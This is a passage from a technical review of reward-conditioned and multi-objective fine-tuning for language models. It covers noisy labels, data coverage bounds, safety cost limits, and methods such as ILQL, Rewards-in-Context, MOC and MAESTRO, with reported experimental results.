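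Labelling each answer with its average rating removes the error, because A is always labelled 4.1 and B 2.2. This is the single-response version of ESPER's fix. Developers rarely have many ratings for the same response, but a reward model can pool ratings of similar ones. If it is trained to minimise the squared error in predicting ratings, its best prediction is the average. A reward model trained on comparisons also ranks A above B, but it does so based on how often raters prefer A. If raters prefer whichever answer they would rate higher and split ties evenly, they choose A about 72% of the time. Under the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, that puts A about 0.9 points above B.

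SteerLM improved after it switched from volunteers' ratings to predicted ones, which is some evidence that this works. But an average hides disagreement. A bland answer that everyone rates 3 would get the same label as a divisive one that gets equal numbers of 1s and 5s. This is the mixing problem Yang and colleagues saw in ESPER.

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) tested noisy labels on text in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. They trained GPT-2 small on 4 million Reddit comments that an automatic filter had scored as harmless (0), moderately toxic (−5) or very toxic (−10). In one version, they added noise by randomly changing each −5 to either 0 or −10.

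| Method | Average score | With noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all comments | −3.51 | −3.48 |
| Imitating only comments labelled harmless | −0.74 | −1.61 |
| ILQL | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ILQL (implicit language Q-learning) is their own method. It trains a network to estimate how much reward each possible next token will lead to, then shifts the language model's probabilities towards tokens with high estimates. A comment that is sometimes labelled harmless and sometimes very toxic gets a low estimate, so the method avoids it.

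The study didn't test reward conditioning on these comments. But an ideal model asked for a score of 0 would reproduce the comments labelled 0, the same ones the filtered model imitated. The noise more than doubled that model's shortfall, so the danger in the A and B example is real. ILQL got perfect scores, but stronger steering made its comments less varied, and human raters almost always noticed the difference.

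Even without added noise, the filtered model fell short of 0, although its training data contained nothing the filter had flagged. Snell and colleagues suggest that it learned to write comments that were almost toxic and sometimes wrote toxic ones. An actual reward-conditioned model could make the same mistake even if its reward model were perfectly consistent.

They also trained models to write comments that would get more upvotes than downvotes. The filtered model scored 7.06 out of 10 when trained on real votes and 7.86 when trained on a reward model's predictions. This is consistent with the argument for predicted labels, but the same reward model graded the comments, which favours training on its predictions.

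### Users and tools over several turns

Snell and colleagues attribute the randomness in a conversation to the other speaker, who may answer in many ways once the assistant ends its turn. Nothing unpredictable happens within an utterance, because the assistant controls its own words. Paster and colleagues also list conversation among the everyday tasks that are random in the way that harms the method. If the label describes the outcome of the whole conversation, a good label may be due to a cooperative user as much as to a good assistant.

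This can undermine a request for safety. Suppose people ask an assistant how to get into a locked phone, and one in ten of them has stolen it. In half of the recorded conversations, the assistant explained at once, which was always helpful but harmful when the user was a thief. In the other half, it first asked for proof of purchase, which was never harmful, but only 60% of those users got the help they wanted. If the operator requests a conversation that is both helpful and harmless, 90% of the conversations with an immediate explanation fit the request, as do 60% of those with a check. The ideal model would therefore explain at once 60% of the time and would help a thief in 6% of all conversations, even though the operator requested no harm. The operator would have to request an unhelpful conversation to get the check every time.

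The model learned from conversations in which immediate explanations turned out well, so it behaves as though the user were honest. Labelling each opening with its average outcome would solve this. An immediate explanation would get 0.9 for harmlessness and a check 1.0, so conditioning on 1.0 would always produce a check.

Tools can be random too. A search engine may return different results tomorrow, and a program with an intermittent fault may pass its tests by luck. An agent that skipped its checks can then earn the same return as one that was careful. A calculator adds no randomness, because its output depends only on the input.

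Hidden information has the same effect as chance. If an agent guesses a password correctly, the text so far didn't determine the outcome, even though nothing in the environment was random. A model that copies the guess in another case will usually fail. For text, whether the method chooses well therefore depends on whether the model can see everything that affects the reward.

#### The same bias in simulated users

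Conditioning on outcomes can also cause errors when it is applied to the user instead of the assistant. Developers often test assistants on simulated users, which are language models trained on past conversations. A common way to control these models is to label each conversation afterwards, for example as one that left the user frustrated, and to condition on that label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study, shows that this produces look-ahead bias. If the old assistant caused the frustration with poor answers, the simulated user will get angry even at a new assistant that answers perfectly.

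In their example, a shop assistant can recommend two items. Customers buy one 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the other 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends the better item should sell 80% of the time. But the simulator draws its outcome labels from the old conversations, so simulated customers still buy only 50% of the time, and the test can't detect that the new assistant is better.

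One could try to correct such a test by giving more weight to the simulated conversations that real users would be more likely to have. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the variance of these weights is at least

(1 + η)ᵀ − 1

where T is the number of turns and η is the smallest variance that any single turn contributes. With η = 0.1, the variance is at least 0.6 after five turns and 5.7 after twenty. In long conversations, a few simulated users would dominate the result.

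Their repairs remove information about the future from the label. The label can instead describe traits fixed before the conversation, such as low patience, or a state that changes at every turn and depends only on what has already happened. Another option is to tell the simulator which assistant it will face. In tests on two sets of conversations, labels for whole conversations distorted the simulated users' behaviour and made it less varied. The repaired simulators avoided this bias and also worked with assistants they had not encountered before.

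For a reward-conditioned assistant, the corresponding fix is to score each reply using only the conversation up to that point. *MindFlow+* (2025), a tool-using customer-service agent, does roughly this. Its training data pair each customer query with several replies, labelled 1 if preferred and 0 if not, and the model learns to write replies given these labels. If a fixed judge assigns the labels, each reply is again a single-response problem and ε returns to zero.

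The drawback is that the judge has to anticipate the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question may look useless on its own but lead to a much better answer two turns later. The ideal label for a reply is the average final outcome after it, which methods like ILQL estimate. A network trained to predict that average is already the main component of a value-based reinforcement learning system, and conditioning is only one way to use it.

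### How much evidence is there from dialogue and games?

There is little direct evidence on return conditioning over several turns of text. The clearest comparison, from Snell and colleagues, uses GPT-2 small. Their model had to question another model about a picture until the answers were enough to identify it. The questioner lost one point for each turn before that and two points whenever an answer was exactly "yes" or "no". It couldn't see the picture, so it couldn't know in advance what a question would achieve.

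| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Imitating all conversations | −10.85 |
| Imitating the best conversations | −7.48 |
| Return conditioning | −6.70 |
| Single-step reinforcement learning | −5.91 |
| ILQL | −5.57 |

Single-step reinforcement learning works like ILQL but estimates the average return if the conversation continues as it typically did in the data, whereas ILQL estimates the return if the conversation continues well.

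Return conditioning clearly beat both kinds of imitation but clearly lost to both methods that estimate returns. The researchers tried twelve targets, from −11 to 0, and reported the best, so a poor choice of target doesn't explain the loss. Single-step learning doesn't plan further improvements, yet it did 0.8 points better than conditioning, which fits the idea that averaging over luck helps. However, the experiment didn't vary the amount of randomness, and the methods differ in other ways, so the results don't establish how much of the gap luck caused.

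Snell and colleagues also tested Wordle, a game in which players guess a hidden word and some guesses are right by luck. They had no return-conditioned model for it, but imitating only the best human games is a close substitute. Each wrong guess lost one point, and this method scored −2.38, compared with −2.13 for ILQL and −2.61 for imitating all games. Imitating successful players still helped, and the loss from copying their luck seems to have been modest.

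Sodhi and colleagues tested single replies in customer-service and booking conversations, mainly with an 82-million-parameter model. A reply earned a reward of 1 if its meaning was close enough to what the human agent had written, and 0 otherwise. On three datasets, conditioning on a reward of 1 raised the share of successful replies from 27.6% to 32.1%, from 13.0% to 17.1% and from 44.6% to 46.0%. Training only on successful replies did about as well. On all three datasets, PPO did worse than conditioning. In a comparison of 100 replies, people also rated the conditioned model's replies most similar to the human agent's.

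Sodhi and colleagues treat this task as deterministic because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. But the reward also depends on the human's reply, which isn't available when the model writes its own, so the reward is partly random given the model's input. Conditioning still worked. The reward had only two levels, and in theory, conditioning on success can't do worse than imitation in that case. The researchers left rewards that depend on several turns to future work.

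Results from longer tasks are encouraging but are weaker evidence about the effect of luck. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) applied return conditioning to text adventure games, where players type commands and rewards are rare. Its agents scored higher than any other type of agent on some of the hardest games, such as *Enchanter*. Conditioning on other descriptions of the goal worked better than conditioning on the sum of future rewards, which suggests that the plain return is not the best label for long tasks. RC-GRPO, which combines reward labels with reinforcement learning, also improved agents that call tools over several turns, but its gains came from both parts together.

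*LMRL Gym* (2023) provides multi-turn tasks for comparing reinforcement learning methods on language models. A more direct test could use these tasks to have the same return-conditioned model talk to partners that vary in predictability. If luck is the main problem, the gap between target and achieved return should grow as the partner becomes less predictable, and labels based on average outcomes should remove most of that gap.

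## What if the requested combination of rewards is rare in the training data?

A model trained on too few responses with the requested combination of rewards has to learn what they look like from those few examples or extrapolate from responses with other rewards. This can fail even when nothing in the task is random, so replacing lucky rewards with averages doesn't help.

### Why rare rewards are hard to learn

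The earlier bound from Brandfonbrener and colleagues assumed unlimited data and perfect training. Without randomness, it allows no gap at all between target and achieved return, however rare the target is. Their second theorem limits how far an actual trained model falls short of the ideal one:

ideal model's average return − trained model's average return ≤ (C / α) × H² × √(2L)

H is again the number of steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The coverage condition must now hold in every situation along the way, so at least a share α of the training sequences that pass through each situation must have gone on to earn exactly the return still requested. C is the largest ratio, across situations, of how often a situation occurs under the ideal model to how often it occurs in the training data. L is the trained model's average error, measured as the KL divergence between the ideal model's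 choices and the trained model's.

Coverage matters because L averages the error over every return in the data. If only 1% of the examples have the requested return, a network can be badly wrong about them and still have a low L. For a single scored response, H is 1, and C is also 1 because the model doesn't choose its prompts. If L is 0.0002 and 10% of the examples have the requested reward, the shortfall is at most 0.2. If only 1% do, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no reward exceeds 1.

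The bound is pessimistic. The error on the requested return alone can be at most L/α, and putting that under the square root replaces 1/α with 1/√α, which lowers the limit for 1% coverage from 2 to 0.2. Collecting more data also helps, but slowly. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis, the part of the bound that depends on the amount of data is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

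### When a longer task needs exponentially more data

In an example from the same study, a program first chooses between two routes. Each right action earns 1 on the fast route and 0.5 on the slow route, and one wrong action ends the rewards. The program that produced the data chose each route half the time, then took the right action 10% of the time on the fast route and 50% on the slow one.

Suppose a user requests a return of 3. The fast route returns exactly 3 after three right actions and then a wrong one, which has probability 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009. The slow route needs six right actions and then a wrong one, which has probability 0.5⁷, or about 0.0078. By Bayes' rule, the ideal model takes the slow route 90% of the time, although the fast one gives twice as much reward per step.

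The model favors the fast route only when the target return is above H/2, because the slow route can't exceed that. At most one run in 10^(H/2) achieves such a return. For a 20-step task (H = 20), that is one run in ten billion, and every two extra steps multiply the data required by ten.

Dynamic programming avoids this problem because it calculates each action's value from the reward it earns and the value of the situation it leads to, so the data doesn't have to include a whole successful run. In the example, 5% of runs include a right action on the fast route, so a few dozen runs are usually enough to learn that this action earns a reward of 1 and can be repeated.

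Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in neural networks. They generated 100 random walks in which a moving point earned 1 per step inside a goal region and lost 1 per step in a ring around it. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few, if any, had a positive return. The return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, the models did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a dynamic programming method.

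Dynamic programming has its own weaknesses. On a task with only 25 good human demonstrations, the Decision Transformer beat both dynamic programming methods in the study, one of which was highly unstable. Dynamic programming performed better with 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task.

### Can the model combine the best parts of different attempts?

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-step task with no randomness. At each step, one action earns 0 and the other earns 1.

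| Sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Return | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Second attempt | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Best sequence | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |

The data include every action at every step, so dynamic programming would find the best sequence. But a return-conditioned model has no example of a return of 2 to learn from. Zhou and colleagues assume that it handles an unfamiliar request by mixing what it learned from familiar ones. Under that assumption, it chooses the worthless first action half the time, so its average return can't exceed 1.5.

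Zhou and colleagues' other proof doesn't depend on that assumption. They construct two tasks with different rewards but identical labelled data. The best first action differs between the two tasks, so any model given only the current situation and the return still to come does badly on at least one.

Language models condition on all the text so far, which rules out this second failure but can cause another. In a test by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, some runs covered the first half of a path to a goal and others covered the second half. A simple return-conditioned network without memory joined the two halves. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because every run in its data from that starting point went somewhere other than the goal. When the researchers added runs that headed in a distracting direction, the simple network failed too, because it had only been following the most common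 action, regardless of the target.

Zhou and colleagues create the missing examples. They train one network to predict how the environment responds and another to imitate the behaviour in the data. The two networks generate simulated runs, and the researchers keep only those with a higher predicted return than any real run. They then train a return-conditioned model on these runs.

One experiment tested this in a maze where half the runs took a detour to the goal and half followed the start of the direct route and stopped. The best run in the data scored 71.8. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2 and the repaired method averaged 91.5. Four methods based on dynamic programming averaged between 26 and 78 and varied widely between training runs. When the data included the direct route, plain return conditioning scored 90 to 113, depending on the network's size, while one of the dynamic programming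 methods scored 12 to 38. Return conditioning can therefore be the better choice when the data includes good examples.

For single responses, methods like Quark can create examples by sampling, without a model of the environment. But sampling can only find combinations that the current model produces at least occasionally. A response that occurs once in ten billion attempts will stay missing from the data unless earlier rounds make it more common.

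### Which limits apply to a single response?

The two-route and two-step examples depend on rewards that add up over several actions, so the problems they show apply to long tasks, such as an agent using tools over many turns. A single scored response counts as one action with one reward and has no separately rewarded parts to combine.

The coverage term in the second theorem remains, and it applies to each prompt. A dataset may contain thousands of very helpful and harmless answers about cooking but almost none about medicines. When asked for a medical answer that scores high on both, the model then has to rely on what it can carry over from the cooking answers.

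Single responses can also have milder versions of the other two problems. Suppose a good report needs ten sound paragraphs, and 30% of the paragraphs in the data are sound. If paragraphs vary independently, only about six reports in a million are sound throughout. One answer may also explain a procedure clearly but leave out the safety precautions, while another includes the precautions but explains them unclearly. An ideal model can't combine the strengths of both in one answer, though an actual network might.

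### A second objective makes coverage thinner

About 10% of the training examples match a request for a score in the top tenth on one reward, but far fewer match a request for scores in the top tenth on two. The table assumes that the scores are normally distributed and that the dataset has 160,000 examples, about the size of HH-RLHF.

| Correlation between the rewards | Responses in the top tenth for both | Number of examples |
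|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | about 5,200 |
| 0 | 1% | 1,600 |
| −0.5 | 0.07% | about 120 |

The correlation in the last row is close to the rank correlation of −0.51 that Fu and colleagues measured between helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF prompts. Coverage there is lower than for a request for one reward by a factor of about 135, so 1/α is higher by the same factor and 1/√α by a factor of about 12. Adding more objectives reduces coverage further. With five independent rewards, fewer than two of the 160,000 examples would be in the top tenth for all of them.

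A positive correlation, like the 0.58 in Tuan and colleagues' data, still leaves a gap, but for a different combination of rewards. With a correlation of 0.5, responses in the top tenth for safety and the bottom tenth for helpfulness make up the same 0.07%.

The HH-RLHF data roughly match the last row. In the Rewards-in-Context study, Yang and colleagues plotted the responses' harmlessness and helpfulness scores. Most responses lie near the centre of the plot, and fewer lie towards the upper right, where both scores are high. Yang and colleagues added the online rounds because of this scarcity.

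Researchers who produce all their own data can place it near the front from the start. For their multi-objective version of the Decision Transformer, Zhu and colleagues recorded 1.8 million runs from six simulated robots, five with two objectives and one with three. Each run came from a controller trained for a preference vector similar to the run's own, so the runs followed the front. They left out impossible preferences, such as wanting a hopping robot to run without leaving the ground. They also made an amateur version of each dataset by randomly disturbing the controllers' actions 65% of the time.

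On the running robot HalfCheetah, their models reached a hypervolume of 5.77 million with expert data and 5.76 million with amateur data, while the controllers that generated the data reached at most 5.79 million. With data that covered the combinations of rewards more thoroughly than human conversations do, conditioning could reproduce nearly the whole Pareto front, even from noisy examples, but it didn't extend it.

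### Requests between and beyond the examples

A request for scores of 1.4 and 0.7 may match no training example, but the model can roughly interpolate from examples with nearby scores, such as 1.3 or 1.5 on the first reward. This works if similar scores go with similar text. If no training response scores above 1 on both rewards, the training loss doesn't constrain what the model does when asked for 3 on both, so the output depends on how the network generalises.

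Evidence is mixed on whether models can meet requests for rewards beyond those in the training data. Yang and colleagues tested one reward at a time and saw potential for requests above the range of the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that low-return examples can help a model learn about high returns if the relationship between them is simple enough. But in their controlled tests, requesting returns absent from the data didn't produce the missing behaviour. Zhu and colleagues say that simple return-conditioned networks tend to become unstable at very large targets, while the Decision Transformer handles them better.

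A very high target may also work simply as a request for the best the model can do. That would explain why Rewards-in-Context got similar results with moderate and extreme requests. This helps someone who wants high scores, but not someone who wants a precise balance, since different targets would produce nearly the same text.

### How far do models miss their targets?

In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) measured this for three simulated walking robots, with three datasets each. They requested returns across the benchmark's whole range, in steps of 100, and ran each robot 30 times per target. The error in the table is the root mean square difference between target and achieved scores, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. The last column gives the average score when the target was high.

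| Method | Error | Score with a high target |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 76.2 |
| QT, which also favours actions with high estimated value | 34.2 | 89.8 |
| Q-Align DT, Yang and Zhang's method | 9.0 | 95.2 |

QT achieved higher returns than the Decision Transformer but followed its targets less closely, because it pushes towards high returns whatever target the user requests. Good performance at the highest target therefore doesn't show that a model can hit lower ones.

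Gaps in the training data explain some of these errors, which can't be due to luck because the simulated physics isn't random. On HalfCheetah, the Decision Transformer behaved almost the same at every target. Its error was 29.2 with data from a mediocre controller and 19.8 when the data also included expert runs. But on the hopping robot, adding expert runs made little difference (16.1 without them and 16.9 with them), so a model can also miss its targets because it makes poor use of the target reward in its input.

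Q-Align DT addresses this directly. A second network, Q, estimates the return that will follow each action. During training, the researchers shift the target by a random amount δ and compare the model's new action with its old one. They add a penalty whenever this condition fails:

sign(δ) × [Q(situation, new action) − Q(situation, old action)] ≥ 0

A higher target must therefore lead to an action whose estimated return is at least as high, and a lower target to an action whose estimated return is no higher. The model gets this signal even in situations where the data contain only one return. Part of the improvement came from an extra layer that helps the network use the target. Without that layer, the average error was about 12.8, still well below the Decision Transformer's. The method also depends on good value estimates, which Yang and Zhang found hard to obtain when rewards were rare.

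### A safety limit is not a target

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots and simulated cars that earn rewards for progress and incur costs for unsafe events, such as collisions. The user sets a limit on the total cost and wants the highest return within it. An earlier method, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), labels each run with its return and cost so users can request both.

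CDT learns to match the requested cost, so training treats a cost that is too low as the same kind of mistake as one that is too high. If a user requests a cost of 20, a run with the same return and a cost of 5 counts as wrong, although anyone who wants to stay below 20 would prefer it.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues extend Brandfonbrener and colleagues' first theorem to this case. Coverage now means the share of runs with exactly the requested return and cost, which is small when safe, successful runs are rare. Their inequality for cost limits how far the achieved cost can fall below the target, but a safety limit needs a bound on how far it can rise above the target. The same argument should give that bound too, since it limits how often the model misses the target in either direction. Like the original bound, theirs is zero when nothing is random, so the theorem on trained models better explains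 why rare requests fail in nearly deterministic tasks.

Their own method, RCDT, keeps both labels and makes three changes to training. It gives more weight to runs with high returns and low costs, favours actions with high estimated returns, and penalises actions with high estimated costs. The penalty's weight λ adjusts itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + β × (estimated cost − reference cost))

The penalty grows when the model's estimated cost is above the reference and shrinks when it is below. β sets how fast the penalty changes.

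The researchers compared the methods on 34 tasks, training one model per task and testing it at three cost limits. Returns are scaled so that the worst run in the data is 0 and the best is 1. Costs are divided by the limit, so a cost above 1 exceeds it.

| Tasks | CDT return | CDT cost | RCDT return | RCDT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 from SafetyGym | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 8 from BulletSafetyGym | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
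| 9 driving tasks from MetaDrive | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Some tasks had large violations despite these averages. CDT exceeded the limit on 11 of the 34 tasks, once by a factor of 3.45. RCDT still exceeded it on 5, by a factor of up to 2.46. Each task's figure is itself an average over runs, so single runs could be worse.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues also removed runs from the data for five of the robots. On HalfCheetah, removing the 40% of runs with the highest returns raised CDT's cost from 0.04 to 1.64 times the limit and RCDT's from 0.08 to 0.75. For the hopping robot, keeping only the top and bottom fifths of the runs raised CDT's cost from 0.22 to 1.50 and lowered its return from 0.61 to 0.24. But when they kept only the top and bottom tenths, its cost was 0.27. Removing runs can cause violations, but removing more of them doesn't always raise the cost further.

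These experiments did not use language models, so applying their results to harmlessness is an inference. A user who requests a harmlessness score of 1.5 probably means at least 1.5, but an ideal reward-conditioned model would aim for exactly 1.5 and avoid a response that scores 2.5 as much as one that scores 0.5. If the user also requests a helpfulness score that rarely occurs with that harmlessness score in the training data, an actual model will probably miss at least one target, and nothing in its training gives harmlessness priority.

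One possible remedy is a control token that means "harmlessness of at least 1.5". By Bayes' rule, an ideal model given this token would never go below the limit, and it could still produce every safer response in the data. The token would also apply to more training responses. If scores are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, 6.7% of responses score at least 1.5, while only 1.3% round to 1.5. A trained model would still sometimes fall below the limit, so a developer who needs a firm limit would have to score each response before showing it and discard those that fail.

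## Does direct optimisation of the trade-off work better?

A reward-conditioned model learns from the reward combinations in its data, so it has trouble learning rare ones. Several research groups optimise the trade-off directly instead. They give the model a preference vector, have it write responses during training, and raise the probability of responses with a high weighted reward. Two such methods from 2026 beat Rewards-in-Context (RiC) in their developers' own tests, but those tests overstate the cost saving and don't show which difference between the methods produced the improvement.

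### Target rewards and preference vectors

A RiC prompt and a preference-conditioned prompt can look almost the same. The first might contain a harmlessness score of 2.8 and a helpfulness score of −1.5, and the second might contain the weights 0.8 and 0.2. A RiC model learns what the scores mean by imitating responses that earned them. The weights describe what a user cares about rather than a response, and the model learns what they mean because training rewards each response with the sum of its reward scores, weighted as its prompt specifies.

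With the usual KL penalty, the ideal model follows the RLHF formula given earlier, with the weighted sum as its reward. In the wasp-nest example, the reference model refused 30% of the time and gave the safe, useful answer 5% of the time. With weights of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, and β = 0.1, the ideal model gives the safe, useful answer 55% of the time and refuses 45% of the time. At β = 0.05, the share of safe, useful answers rises to 90%. Even a small weight on helpfulness favours the more helpful of two harmless answers, whereas a low helpfulness target steers the model towards an unhelpful one.

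Preference vectors have drawbacks too. A user can't ask for a particular level of an objective, such as mild humour, because more always counts as better. Weighted sums also miss trade-offs where the Pareto front bends inwards, and evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced results, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* notes. Maximising a reward also gives up the protection that a moderate target offers against rare flaws.

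### Earlier methods

The RiC study already introduced the two simplest approaches: a separate RLHF run for each preference vector, and Rewarded Soups, which blends the parameters θ of one expert model per objective:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_K θ_K

The experts must share an architecture and a starting point. Training never tests the blended models, so they aren't guaranteed to be the best ones for intermediate preferences. Bone Soups (2025) trains its experts on mixtures of the rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and accounts for those mixtures when it merges the experts.

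*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods from 2024 that train a single adjustable model by building the preference vector into its parameters. Panacea uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. It factors each correction into three matrices and inserts the user's preference vector into the middle one, where it sets how strongly each part of the correction applies. *Conditioned Language Policy* (2024) combines several copies of some parameters in proportions that depend on the preference vector. Unlike Rewarded Soups, it optimises these combinations during training. The paper reports better trade-offs than earlier methods achieved.

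Other methods build on DPO. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces MODPO and reports that it needs about a third of the computation of RLHF. RiC outperformed MODPO in the RiC study. Online DPO with several objectives (MO-ODPO, 2025) trains one model with the weights in its prompt. The model writes two responses, and the one with the higher weighted reward becomes the preferred example. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, and the other scores 0.3 and 0.7. Weights of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness favour the first by 0.76 to 0.38, and swapping the weights favours the second by 0.62 to 0.34. But if one response is better on both objectives, it is preferred whatever the weights are, so the model cannot learn from that pair how to adapt to different weights.

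This may be why an attempt to reproduce MO-ODPO failed. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, the method's results stayed bunched together even after extra passes through the data. The paper attributes the failure to its own setting, where the starting model's responses may have varied too little. The original study used a larger model and trained all its parameters.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* addresses another problem: when two objectives require opposite changes to the model, a weighted average of the changes can make one objective worse. The method corrects each update in favour of the objective that would gain least, and uses the user's weights to cap the correction. It converges to a point where small changes can't improve the weighted loss, which is also where ordinary training on that loss should end up. Any advantage must therefore come from reaching such a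 point faster or reaching a better one. In tests on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, the method found better trade-offs than the earlier methods it was compared with.

The newest method in this line, *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026), dates from November.

### Multi-Objective Control

Multi-Objective Control (MOC), the method in *One Model for All*, puts the weights at the start of the prompt. Its developers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on good responses from HH-RLHF. They then trained it with PPO on eleven preference vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. MOC maximises two quantities:

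1. the weighted sum of the PPO objectives for the separate rewards
2. −max(0, D − 0.1), where D is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the preference vector

The second quantity penalises rewards that are out of proportion to the user's weights. A small simulation illustrates why this can help. A fisherman has 200 steps to spend on fishing or gathering wood, and each attempt succeeds half the time, so the two totals add up to about 100. If wood has a weight of 0.6, gathering only wood scores 60 and an even split scores 50. The weighted sum is therefore highest for all wood or all fish unless the weights are equal. PPO models trained on the weighted sum mostly pursued one activity, while a single MOC model came close to the requested split for all nine preference vectors.

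To compare rewards with weights, the researchers put them on a similar scale:

scaled reward = (reward − running average) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1

An average response therefore scores 1. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to rewards 0.4 and 1.6 standard deviations below average. No weight exceeds 1, so the penalty alone never sets a target above average. MOC in effect combines a preference vector with a target reward, and only the preference vector pushes quality up.

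At each step, MOC weights the two quantities so that their combined gradient is as short as possible. The combined step is then known to improve both, unless no step can. Computing every gradient separately would take a lot of computation for a language model, so the researchers derived an upper bound that needs only PPO's estimates of how much better each choice was than expected. Training took about as much computation as RLHF for a single objective, and the 7B model fitted on one GPU with 48 GB of memory.

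Both parts of the objective matter. The researchers removed each in turn from a version based on Qwen2.5-7B. Kendall's tau in the table is 1 if the trade-offs come out in the same order as the requested weights, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 10.91 | 0.96 |
| Weighted reward only | 6.33 | 0.56 |
| Distance penalty only | 1.87 | 0.02 |

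The last row makes sense because the penalty only targets average or worse responses. The middle row, plain direct optimisation with the weights in the prompt, is more surprising because it did worse than RiC did with Llama 2 in the same study. The base models differ, but direct optimisation clearly doesn't guarantee good trade-offs.

The main comparison used Llama 2 7B for every method.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness |
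|---|---|---|
| MOC | 10.22 | 14.18 |
| RiC | 9.26 | 6.69 |
| RLHF, one run per preference vector | 9.05 | 6.77 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.91 | 6.10 |

MOC also put its trade-offs in the right order for both pairs, while RiC had tau values of 0.91 and 0.78. RLHF was at a disadvantage on hypervolume because it covered only five preference vectors, and adding points cannot lower the hypervolume.

MOC beat RiC in every test, but the size of its lead is uncertain because it varied between tests. In the main comparison, MOC led by 10% for harmlessness and helpfulness and by 112% for humour and helpfulness. With four sets of random weights that MOC hadn't trained on, it led by 35% to 60% for the first pair and only 2% to 21% for the second. The tests with random weights used a different reference point and covered less of the front, which affects the percentages.

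On Reddit summaries, where RiC did best in its own study, MOC scored 17.56 and RiC 14.05. But this version of MOC used the newer Llama 3 8B, while RiC apparently still used Llama 2 7B, so the result is weak evidence about the methods. With three objectives, MOC's hypervolume was 50.3 and RiC's 27.6. Control weakened for both, with an average tau of 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for RiC.

All these scores came from reward models, not human judges. One sample shows why that matters. A user asked how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten. With all the weight on helpfulness, MOC suggested approaching slowly or throwing food. With all the weight on humour, it suggested a really big hat. With equal weights, it recommended enchantments and leather armour, as if the question were about a video game.

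### MAESTRO

The best selection of preference vectors for training a preference-conditioned model differs between tasks. Lee, Cho and Park show in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same approach left the model with a very narrow range of trade-offs, and training mostly on extreme weights restored the range.

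During training, MAESTRO adjusts how it selects preference vectors. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter α per objective. With two objectives, α = (1, 1) makes all weights equally likely, (5, 5) favours balanced weights, and (0.5, 0.5) favours extreme ones. Training alternates between changing this distribution and changing the model.

1. The system draws eight preference vectors, and the model answers a prompt for each.
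2. The reward models score the answers. Each score becomes a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how the answer compares with the others in the batch, so an objective with a wide range of scores doesn't dominate.
3. The system shifts the distribution towards preference vectors with low weighted scores.
4. It draws 64 preference vectors from the new distribution and trains the model on them with PPO, using the original rewards.

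The shift in step 3 multiplies each parameter by a factor:

αᵢ ← αᵢ × exp(−η gᵢ)

Here gᵢ estimates how much the average score would rise if αᵢ increased, and η sets the size of the change. If more weight in one area would lower the average score, the distribution moves there. Limits on α stop the distribution from settling on a single preference vector.

The aim is to protect preferences that could be poorly served when training maximises the average reward. Suppose 10% of preference vectors are hard to serve. A change that raises the reward by one point for the other 90% and lowers it by one point for the hard 10% increases the average by 0.8. Ordinary training would therefore favour the change, although it lowers the worst result by one point.

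But a low score doesn't always mean the model needs more training. With the earlier trade-offs A = (9, 2), B = (5, 5) and C = (2, 9), a user with weights of (1, 0) can get a score of 9, but a user with equal weights can get at most 5.5. MAESTRO would treat the second user as badly served even if the model could do no better. The researchers did see lower scores near the middle than at the extremes. They describe the update as a heuristic, but it matched or beat all three fixed distributions they tried on HH-RLHF. The gain was modest for the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, and large for the one between humour and helpfulness.

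#### Results

The researchers wrote the request in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Reddit summaries and BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful questions. The table gives averages over five training runs. The first two hypervolume columns are for BeaverTails. The worst weighted reward and the GPU hours are also for BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives.

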